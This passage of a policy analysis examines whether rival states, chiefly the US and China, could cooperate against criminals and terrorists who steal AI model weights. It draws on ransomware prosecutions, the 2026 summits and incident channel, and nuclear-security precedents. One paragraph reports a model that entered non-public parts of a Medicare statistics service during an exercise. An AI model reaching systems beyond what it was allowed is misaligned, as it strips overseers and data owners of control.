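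Rival states have found joint operations much harder than exchanging warnings. Russia gave the United States intelligence and logistical help in Afghanistan after the attacks of September 2001. But American officials came to suspect that Moscow mainly wanted to link Chechen separatists to al-Qaeda, and four CIA veterans recalled that colleagues called the exchange the "Global War on Chechen terrorism". Colin Clarke, in RAND's *Russia Is Not a Viable Counterterrorism Partner for the United States* (2018), called the idea of a common enemy misleading. In Syria, he wrote, the United States fought the Islamic State because it exported terrorism, while Russia fought it mainly because it threatened President Bashar al-Assad. Clarke's argument is strong against joint campaigns but weaker against tip-offs, because two governments that disagree about who counts as a terrorist can still both want to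 prevent the bombing of a cathedral.

### Why hackers could work from Russia

Russian police once helped Americans catch Russian hackers. Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals* describes the case of Vladimir Levin, a St Petersburg programmer who in 1994 moved nearly $11 million out of Citibank customers' accounts. Russian police seized computers used in the crime and let the FBI copy one, which held the main evidence. A former FBI agent says they also told the bureau about Levin's travel plans, so that British police could arrest him in London.

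A few years later the FBI asked Russia for help with break-ins at American military and government networks. The Russian police were eager at first, but they found that the hackers worked for their own government, through groups that were fronts for the FSB. According to the FBI's representative in Moscow, an apologetic Russian official then offered him a drink and told him that the police could do no more.

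Ransomware gangs, which lock a victim's files and demand payment, benefited from this reluctance. Hackers in Russia believed that the authorities would leave them alone as long as they robbed only foreigners. To avoid Russian victims, some wrote software that checks a computer's language settings and shuts down if it finds Russian. The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2023) called Russia a haven for ransomware criminals.

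Some gangs were also useful to the Russian state. Britain's National Crime Agency said Evil Corp, a gang accused of robbing hundreds of banks, had spied on NATO countries on the orders of Russian intelligence before 2019, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). *Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report by Recorded Future, which sells intelligence about hackers, draws on leaked chats from a gang called Conti. One senior member gave Russian military intelligence a list to review, possibly of past targets. Another Russian agency was paying him, or taking bribes from him, and wanted information about Covid-19. Recorded Future accepts that this evidence is anecdotal.

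Recorded Future also found that Russia's protection of cybercriminals has limits. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the servers of services that laundered money for criminals, including the Cryptex exchange. About a week later Russian investigators announced that they had arrested nearly 100 people connected with the services and seized roubles worth $16 million. Senior figures from Conti and its sister gang Trickbot, whom European police had put on their most-wanted list, mostly remained free. Recorded Future argues that Russia treats money launderers as expendable but protects hackers who have intelligence contacts.

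### The arrests of January 2022

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden raised ransomware with Putin at their summit in Geneva the next month, and they set up a group of experts from the White House and the Kremlin. The Americans used the group to give Russia information about individuals attacking American infrastructure from Russian soil, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022).

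On 14 January 2022 Russia's FSB announced that it had arrested 14 suspected members of the REvil gang at the request of the United States, RFE/RL reported. An American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack. The arrests suggest that Russia could find suspected hackers when it wanted to.

Russia also had more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine when it made the arrests, and it invaded six weeks later. The American official said that, in Washington's view, the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine, but declined to speak for the Kremlin's motives. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) mentioned observers who thought Russia could have acted months earlier and was now creating a distraction.

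The exchange stopped. Oleg Khramov, a Russian security official, says the White House withdrew from the group in March 2022 (Interfax, *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington*, 2025). An American spokesperson said only that the group had not met since the war began (CyberScoop, *REvil prosecutions reach a dead end, Russian media reports*). CyberScoop also quoted a suggestion that the former defendants' experience would help Russia's special services against Ukrainian hackers.

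Russian courts eventually convicted some of the REvil gang. Four members received sentences of four and a half to six years, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. Four others received five years, but the court released them because they had already served the time, according to CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*. In December 2025, Khramov said that cooperation could resume if Washington wanted it.

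The invented countries A and B help to explain why the arrests were so rare. Suppose a gang in B does 100 units of harm a year in A and none in B. Arresting the gang would leave B 15 units worse off, 5 from making the arrests and 10 from losing the gang's services to its spies. B therefore needs more than 15 units of benefit, such as trade or relief from sanctions, before arrests are worthwhile. A would gain by offering that, but it has to keep offering it, because B never comes to fear the gang. Biden's diplomacy may have offered Moscow enough in January 2022, but Washington had little goodwill left to offer once the war began.

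### The 2015 agreement between the United States and China

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for raising unanswered requests. The agreement followed reports that the United States was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies.

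The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. Stealing an American company's model weights to help a Chinese developer would violate it, but stealing them for the Chinese army arguably would not.

The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that Xi's reorganisation of the army and American pressure, including charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014, had contributed. The hackers may also have become harder to detect. So the agreement probably reinforced a decline that was already under way.

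The agreement between the United States and China on hacking did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was well beyond its bounds. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working with China's Ministry of State Security to break into more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and their ministerial talks had lapsed.

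The hotline opened in 2016, but there is little public evidence that it helped solve any crimes. In December 2015, China said it had arrested hackers who stole the personnel records of millions of American government employees, and that they were criminals with no connection to the state. American officials had suspected Chinese intelligence, and outsiders could not check whether the right people were in custody. The United States and Russia had agreed in 2013 on a direct line for cyber incidents, a forerunner of the incident channel Trump and Xi announced in 2026. Zero Day could not establish whether the US-Russian line ever helped an investigation.

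China and the United States now argue mainly about hacking by states. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that in December 2025 Washington paused planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon, a campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data to hackers linked to Beijing. Officials worried that the sanctions would damage a trade deal. When asked about hacking after the May 2026 summit, Trump said, "what they do, we do too."

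### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

A treaty could replace these fragile two-way arrangements with a general duty to help. Russia started negotiations for one in 2019, and the UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Around 70 states, including Russia, China and Britain, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, as did the European Union. The United States did not sign there. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification.

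Members must make it a crime to break into computer systems, which would cover a hacker who steals model weights. They must also help one another collect electronic evidence. A country may refuse to extradite its own citizens, but it must then put the case to its own prosecutors if asked. Russia prosecuted REvil hackers at home without any treaty, and they received short sentences.

Human rights groups and technology companies object that the duty to share evidence covers any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, even if it doesn't involve hacking. A government that jails people for criticism could use it to ask for their messages. Companies also fear that vague definitions would expose good-faith security researchers to prosecution. Defenders reply that members can refuse requests that appear intended to punish someone for their political opinions. But a government protecting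 a useful gang could also claim that a request was political.

### When rivals helped each other

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What the request or promise concerned | Whom the group threatened | Use of the group to the host government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg, 2017 | One cell planning bombings | Both countries | None | Arrests |
| Crocus City Hall, 2024 | A named venue, with an imprecise date | Both countries | None | Early precautions, then public dismissal |
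| REvil, 2022 | Individual suspects | Mainly Americans | Apparently little | 14 arrests |
| Conti and Trickbot leaders | Individual suspects | Mainly Western countries | Intelligence | Most remained free |
| Chinese commercial hacking, 2015 | A whole type of spying | American companies | High, since many hackers worked for the state | A fall, then a return |

Cooperation went best when the threat was specific, the group endangered both countries, the helper had to reveal little and the host government had no use for the group. REvil and Conti both robbed foreigners from Russian soil, so the last condition best explains why Russia arrested members of REvil but not the leaders of Conti. All four conditions roughly held before the Crocus City Hall attack, yet Putin still distrusted the American warning. The sample is small and probably skewed because, as Beebe points out, failures against terrorism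 nearly always become public while successes tend to stay secret.

Thieves who planned to post a stolen model's weights online, or to use the model to release a virus, would meet most of these conditions. A gang that used the model only against foreign banks would be more like Conti, and a stolen model seems most useful to criminals for hacking.

If Washington told Beijing or Moscow which gang had an American company's stolen weights, the police who raided the gang could keep a copy. The CIA's warning about the St Petersburg cell carried no such risk, because Russia gained only its own safety from it. A warning about a stolen model would therefore work best if the rival already had an equally good one. A company whose best model had just been stolen might prefer not to report the theft.

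## What Washington and Beijing have agreed about AI since 2024

A government that discovers the theft of a model needs someone to call in the rival capital. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, the most concrete result of talks that began in Geneva in May 2024.

On the rivalry view, neither side should have given up much in those talks, while on the shared-threat view, the talks should have led towards joint work against terrorists and criminals. The record is easy to misread because American officials announced some of the most relevant results alone. The table separates statements made by both governments from those made by only one.

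| Meeting | What both governments stated | What only one government stated |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had discussed the risks of AI | US: worries about misuse of AI, including by China. China: objections to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | They would hold government talks on AI | US: a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors |
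| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue, with another exchange in November, and an incident channel | US: a new name for AI. China: Xi's proposal to prevent misuse of AI together |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The presidents had discussed cooperation on AI | US: humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |

### Geneva and Lima

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University. Officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. Some of the misuse that the Americans complained about was China's own, so the talks did not focus on terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the failure partly on a mismatch between the political and technical members of the two delegations. Experts on testing models are unlikely to make much progress with diplomats whose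 job is to protest about chip controls.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the pledge, which makes it one of the firmest agreements of the period. It required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. Neither can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The pledge covers only each government's own weapons and does not address terrorists' use of AI. The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* notes that little further cooperation followed before May 2026 because China was set on narrowing the American lead.

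### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a joint protocol against non-state actors in May 2026, Lawder reported. His announcement is the best official evidence for the view that the two countries face a shared threat.

Five days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed on talks between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned neither a protocol nor non-state actors.

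China may have agreed to more in private than it wanted to announce. Bessent told CNBC that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the guardrails and then take them to the rest of the world. A Chinese spokesman could hardly endorse that in public, even if his government was worried about the same criminals. It is equally possible that Bessent described an American hope as a joint plan.

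Bessent also said he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI at all if China were ahead. Chinese state media gave the opposite explanation that summer, saying Washington had asked for the talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand (Asia Times, 2026). Each public thus heard that the other side was talking out of weakness. Neither explanation has much to do with terrorists. If Bessent is right, China's interest in talking would fade as it caught up, whatever happened to the threat from gangs.

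### What the September texts contain

On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, in New York for economic talks that also covered AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

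This arrangement gives the talks senior officials who meet often, which the Geneva talks lacked. But the same officials also negotiate tariffs, so they can easily turn a safety measure into a trade concession. The Carnegie researchers who warned against a "chips for safety" bargain would have reason to worry. Trade negotiators are also unlikely to know how to secure a server that holds model weights, so they would need to bring people who do.

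The press reported American proposals that month for the two countries to monitor AI-directed attacks together and for laboratories to police themselves. Joint monitoring would have been a large step because it would have required each government to show the other some of what it sees on its own networks. Self-policing by laboratories would require almost nothing of either government.

Trump seemed to want less than either. Hours before he received Xi at the White House on 24 September, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Department of Justice was the American guardrail. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) compares this post with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the meeting, in which Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and Trump called for stronger cooperation. Xi's phrase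 is the closest the Chinese accounts come to Bessent's aim in May. It could cover a terrorist with a stolen model, but also a company that deceives its customers or an army that uses AI recklessly.

After the summit, the United States and China both announced that they would hold a dialogue on AI "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House published its list of results late on the night of 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both passages on AI, which are nearly identical. Before the lists came out, the summit seemed to have ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September.

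The two governments' accounts differ in two small ways. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and the Chinese government "in" November. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also used "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's new name for AI, and announced that the two sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese government kept using "AI", and only the White House reported an agreement on the new term.

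Neither passage mentions non-state actors, stolen models or the protocol. The aim Bessent announced in May had dropped out of the agreed wording within about four months. Officials can still discuss thieves under the heading of "risks", but nothing obliges them to, because exchanging views only requires a government to attend.

Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments did more in a related field, agreeing to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They also extended their trade truce by two months. Wu writes that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the resulting working groups.

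### What the incident channel lacks

In New York, Bessent had pressed for the channel, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". He later said it would let either government quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Two months after the agreement, public documents still did not explain who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either government should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

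Whether a theft counts as an "incident" depends on the missing definition. Suppose thieves copy an American company's model weights, but the model has not malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet. If "incident" means a model that gets out of control, the theft does not count. If it means serious harm, the theft counts only after the thieves attack somebody, when a warning is less useful. Only a definition that covers the loss of a dangerous model would help the other government prepare.

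Recent accidents are also hard to classify. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. The incident did not harm China, but Chinese officials might well want to know that an American model could do this.

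The example of the invented countries A and B gives a rough idea of how much a warning helps. Each year, B has a 6 percent risk of a theft that would do A 100 units of harm. If a prompt warning let A avoid a fifth of that harm, for example by having its banks repair their software early, the channel would prevent about 1.2 units of harm a year if B reported every theft, and 0.6 if it reported half of them. Better security in B's labs prevented 3.92. A warning line is therefore worth having, but it provides only part of the benefit of better security, and it depends on B's willingness to admit an embarrassing failure.

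The channel might be more useful for preventing the mistaken retaliation that Kyle Chan of Brookings warned about. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for warnings and responses, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. If a gang ran a stolen American model against Chinese banks, an American official could use the channel to explain that the model had been stolen. But Beijing would probably believe this only if Washington had admitted the theft before the attack, because an admission made after the model was caught would look like an excuse.

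Chan suggests that the two countries start with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, although he expects distrust to get in the way. Some of the groundwork already exists outside government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of meetings at think tanks and universities where American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI. Those experts cannot staff the line, but they could draft a definition of an incident more freely than officials can, since nobody would take their draft as a government's position.

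### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he wanted the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

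This agenda was fuller than the one in the September texts, but it came from one side. China's public summary did not list these areas of work, EconoTimes noted. The agenda had also moved away from theft. Testing before release shows a company what a model can do, which may help it decide how closely to guard the weights, but testing alone does not stop anyone from copying them. Bessent added that the two governments "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

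Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. In the Chinese ministry's account, Trump also called for cooperation, but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump told NBC News afterwards that guardrails were positive, at least at a minimal level. When asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026).

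The next day Bessent announced the summit's main result on AI. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

In the same interview, Bessent described the agreement as requiring human involvement in "any" military decision and as requiring it only in "major" operations. The first version would bar both countries from fielding a drone that picks its own targets, while the second would allow it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained by 28 November how the accord would work. The Shenzhen accord extends the Lima pledge to other weapons and has the same weakness, which is that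 neither side can see into the other's command posts to check compliance. It also does not cover terrorists.

The November session of the dialogue may not have taken place. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and no public report of a separate session had appeared by early December. Officials could have met privately, or could count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised "exchange". The governments announced no rules for the incident channel.

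The two governments also disagree about where any wider rules should come from. Guo said in September that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). At a meeting in October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI. This disagreement need not stop the two governments from guarding their own labs, but it would hinder a rule for all countries, such as a duty to prosecute people who steal models.

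### New chip restrictions

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said afterwards that Washington had curtailed this remote access.

China can still buy some advanced American chips with a licence. The best is the H200, from the second tier of Nvidia's range. In May, Lawder reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy it. Bessent said in November that few orders had come, because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

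The restrictions are a better guide to American priorities than the statements because they reduce American companies' sales. The United States has accepted those losses to slow China down, but neither country has announced a comparable sacrifice to work with the other on keeping models from gangs. This fits the rivalry view well.

Xi still received Trump in Shenzhen, and the talks also survived the distillation dispute. People who hold the shared-threat view could take this as a sign that the two governments want to keep talking whatever else happens. But the survival of the AI talks would be stronger evidence if they had been held separately, because trade was also at stake in all these meetings and neither government would have cancelled a tariff negotiation lightly.

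Restrictions on rented chips could also hinder thieves. If cloud companies in every country had to verify their customers' identities, renting chips would be harder for a gang with a stolen model as well as for Chinese developers. A ban that applies only to Chinese customers would not affect the gang's options.

Bessent also described the danger differently in November. In May the worry was Mythos, an American model. After Shenzhen he warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and he called the American lead the best defence against them. He did not say who the attackers were. Since most leading Chinese models are free to download, his warning comes close to the diffusion view, but his answer was to compete harder. The September passages do not mention open-weight models.

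### Theft and terrorism in each government's own documents

Both governments have expressed concern in official documents about terrorists using AI and about the theft of models. A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised version warns that extremists and terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The 2024 version lists the theft of a model's parameters, or weights, as a risk. It treats such theft largely as a loss of intellectual property and trade secrets, and as a source of unreliable results if the intruder tampers with the model.

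The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that government agencies work with developers to protect AI from hackers and insiders. It also recommends that the government test frontier models for the help they could give with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The White House's public complaints about theft have mostly been about China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed the April memo by Trump's science adviser on Chinese theft of frontier AI among the grievances surrounding the May summit.

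The two sets of documents overlap most on terrorists' misuse of AI and less on theft, which each government describes mainly as harm to the owner. Terrorists stealing model weights would involve both issues, and Bessent's remark in May about keeping non-state actors from obtaining models came closer to addressing this case than either set of documents. An agreement on such thefts would be easier for China to sign if it left out the word "theft", which Chinese officials have come to see as an accusation against their own companies.

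Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of leading economies in Miami in mid-December. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cited sources who said that Washington had stripped down the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for the two presidents. Reuters expected them to finish business there on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods from each country and on the future of the trade truce, but listed nothing about AI. The presidents could still use the meeting to settle who answers the incident line, which would take a few minutes and require no concessions from either.

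## What rivals could do together about stolen weights

After 1991, Americans and Russians worked out how to guard things that a thief has to carry away, such as nuclear warheads. Some of their best methods won't work for model weights, which a thief can copy. But weights are useless without computer chips, so governments can still watch the chips after a theft.

### How weights differ from warheads

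Careful weighing might have caught the engineer who stole 1.5 kilograms of uranium from the plant at Podolsk, because the plant's stock was short by that amount. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a company can only check who opened the file and how much data left the building. An intruder with enough access may be able to alter those records.

Governments cannot undo a theft of model weights. Project Sapphire permanently removed a danger by moving uranium from Kazakhstan to Tennessee, but police who seize stolen weights cannot know whether the gang has another copy. No treaty can limit the number of copies, since inspectors would have no way to count them. Governments can try to prevent the first copy, but after that they can only make the copies harder to use.

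Stolen weights lose their value much faster than stolen uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years. A stolen model gives a gang an advantage only until free models catch up. If that takes four months, keeping the gang from running its copy for eight weeks cuts the advantage nearly in half.

The Soviet warheads belonged to a state, whose ministries could sign agreements about them, but frontier models belong to companies. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from criminals and insiders, while others have made no public promises about security, according to Bengio and colleagues. A president cannot credibly promise a rival that his country's labs are secure unless he can make the companies secure them. The US government has some power over American companies. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's new models, and the company withdrew its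 public model, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount.

Unlike Russia in the 1990s, neither country needs the other's money. But each has information that the other cannot buy, such as who is trying to steal models and what a stolen model can do.

Stolen weights are useless until somebody loads them onto chips. A gang would need roughly 15 to 32 data-centre chips to run a model with 2 trillion weights. Chips are more like enriched uranium than weights are, because a gang cannot copy them, but it would need a much smaller share of the world's supply. The world's 1,800 tonnes of weapons-usable material would make 72,000 bombs at 25 kilograms each, so one bomb takes 1/72,000 of the stock. If the world had ten million suitable chips, a round number for illustration, 32 of them would be less than 1/300,000. A gang could also rent chips instead of stealing them, and inspectors counting chips would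 then find none missing, so it is more useful to know who is renting them.

### What people have proposed

In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes that the United States and China agree on safety guidelines for models that companies offer to the public, share information about people who try to misuse models, and set up formal and informal emergency lines. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 covers part of the last proposal. The guidelines would not stop a thief, who can remove a model's refusals.

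Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, wants a crisis mechanism in which the two governments define red lines on several subjects, including model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase of talks. They would put off defining red lines until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

Their objection is strongest against red lines that limit what a country may build or release. A red line against all model theft would also fail, because each country's spies want the other's models and neither government would keep the promise. A red line against theft by criminals and terrorists would require much less of both governments. Neither wants these groups to have a frontier model, so the hard part is agreeing on what each government must do when they get one.

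For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China, and six people from unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve subjects for dialogue. The former officials gave only two better than even odds of being productive: nuclear risk, and using new models to close holes in open-source software. Risks from non-state actors still ranked among the leading subjects when Kimmel combined feasibility with importance. The sample is tiny and comes mostly from one former diplomat's contacts.

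The table sets out six possible measures.

| Measure | What the rival would learn | Whether anyone could check compliance | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a theft | That thieves got into a lab, and roughly what the model can do | Only later, if the stolen copy turns up | US-Soviet agreements of 1971 and 1987 |
| Information on groups seeking models | Hackers' methods, and perhaps whom the other side is watching | Only by whether the tips prove accurate | Warnings about terrorist plots |
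| Common security standards | General practice | Partly, through auditors | International standards for encryption |
| Direct help with security | Possibly how real labs protect themselves | Yes, if experts can visit | Nunn-Lugar and the Beijing nuclear security centre |
| A duty on every state | What each government chooses to report | Laws are easy to check, enforcement is not | Resolution 1540 |
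| Joint response after a theft | Some of the model's abilities and some cloud customers' activity | Partly, because software fixes are visible | Joint work against money laundering |

### Warning of a theft

In the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (U.S. State Department, 1971), the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The side whose weapon was involved would also make every effort to destroy it or make it harmless. For its own security arrangements, each side promised only to maintain and improve them "as it deems necessary", so neither had to open a depot to the other.

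A similar agreement on weights could require each government to notify the other when it learns that a non-state actor has copied a model above an agreed level of ability. Nobody can make a stolen copy harmless, so the owner's government might instead promise to help fix the software that the model can attack. The first message could leave out how the thief got in and where the copy might be. Leaving out the location would make it harder for the rival's spies to find the copy first.

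The nuclear promise was easier to keep, because Moscow would have had every reason to tell Washington about an accidental missile launch before Washington retaliated. A company whose model is stolen may face no consequences for months if it stays silent, and it may not even tell its own government. Each country would therefore need to require its companies to report such thefts. In January 2025 RAND noted that all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, and suggested that American officials could learn from how it worked. RAND also considered incident reporting a safer subject for cooperation than technical work, because it was less likely to help China's AI developers.

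A second agreement, in 1987, gave the Americans and Soviets a permanent channel for such messages. It grew partly out of proposals by Senators Sam Nunn, later of the Nunn-Lugar programme, and John Warner. According to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), each government set up a centre in its own capital, and the two were connected by a direct satellite link separate from the leaders' hotline. The centres had no role in managing crises. They began with two kinds of notice, both about missile launches, and later carried notices under several other treaties. Either side could also send messages as a gesture of goodwill. All messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise, and representatives of the two centres met at least once a year.

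Routine messages, such as notices about accidents and new safety rules, give a centre's staff a reason to be at their desks and get to know their counterparts. That might make them more likely to answer in a crisis, though leaders could still order them not to. Kimmel recalls that in 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the line meant for such crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

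The nuclear centres opened 29 months after President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to have experts explore the idea. At that pace, the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 would open in February 2029. The final stage, from signing the agreement to opening the centres, took only six and a half months.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes regular talks modelled on those between the American and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, set up procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would give each side a limited way to check on the other. For example, if a stolen model were used in an attack and the Americans had already known about the theft, Chinese officials could ask why they hadn't reported it.

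The R Street Institute wants Washington to avoid binding commitments to Beijing, but it supports crisis channels because they do not hold back American AI. A duty to report thefts would be a binding commitment, but it would not hold back AI development either.

### Information about the thieves

Hackers who fail at one lab may try another, perhaps in the rival country. Chan suggests exchanging examples of what malicious users asked a model to do, how they behaved, what they probably intended and who they might be. For thefts, the most useful information would be about the software hackers used to break in, the bribes they offered employees and any attempts to sell stolen models.

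Rival governments can exchange thieves' methods more safely than suspects' names. A description of a bribery attempt lets every lab warn its staff and reveals little about the government that shares it. An American list of suspects would show the rival whom American intelligence is watching, and some of those people may work for the rival's spies. Either government could also list a political exile as a terrorist. American officials suspected Russia of something similar when it linked Chechen separatists to al-Qaeda.

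Each side could see whether the other's tips were good, but not whether the other was sharing everything it knew. The CIA's warning about the St Petersburg cell convinced the Kremlin because Russian police found the cell. If a warning leads to nothing, the government that received it may be more likely to ignore the next one.

Companies could do some of this themselves. Before the September summit, American officials suggested that American and Chinese labs could share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The labs' security staff could exchange samples of malicious software without revealing whom their countries' intelligence agencies were watching. American companies might hold back, though, because they accuse some of the Chinese labs of distilling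 their models.

### Common security standards

Some kinds of joint technical work are riskier than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, compares four: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and tests of what models can do. The paper assesses whether each might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or let a partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software the two sides wrote together.

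They judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A protocol mostly records what both sides already know, so neither learns much. Joint tests of a model's hacking ability are harder because the methods that draw out its best performance can also make it more useful to an attacker. Shared computing infrastructure could run almost anything, including research into harmful systems.

Bucknall and colleagues include standards for protecting weights among the possible protocols. Countries would agree on general methods and on ways for an outsider to confirm that weights are protected without gaining access to them. Each lab would still keep its own security arrangements secret. Countries have already written encryption standards together through the International Organization for Standardization while keeping their own systems secure.

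In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) offer some candidates for such a standard. They asked more than 20 people from industry, government and civil society to rank work on AI security. Confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, came fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights came eighth. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could profit from wider standards, as they disclose.

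The two governments might disagree about how strict to make a standard. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a world in which countries deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. They write that this requires labs to be secure enough to keep out non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop gangs and terrorists but not the best state spies, comes close to this. It is also probably the level that both countries' intelligence agencies would object to least.

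The gap between gangs and spies may close, however. In RAND's ranking, a leading gang has ten experienced people and many state groups have a hundred. If AI lets ten criminals do what now takes a hundred state hackers, labs will need SL4 to stop the gang, and that will also stop many intelligence agencies. The two governments would have to decide whether they cared more about keeping weights from criminals or about letting their own agencies steal them.

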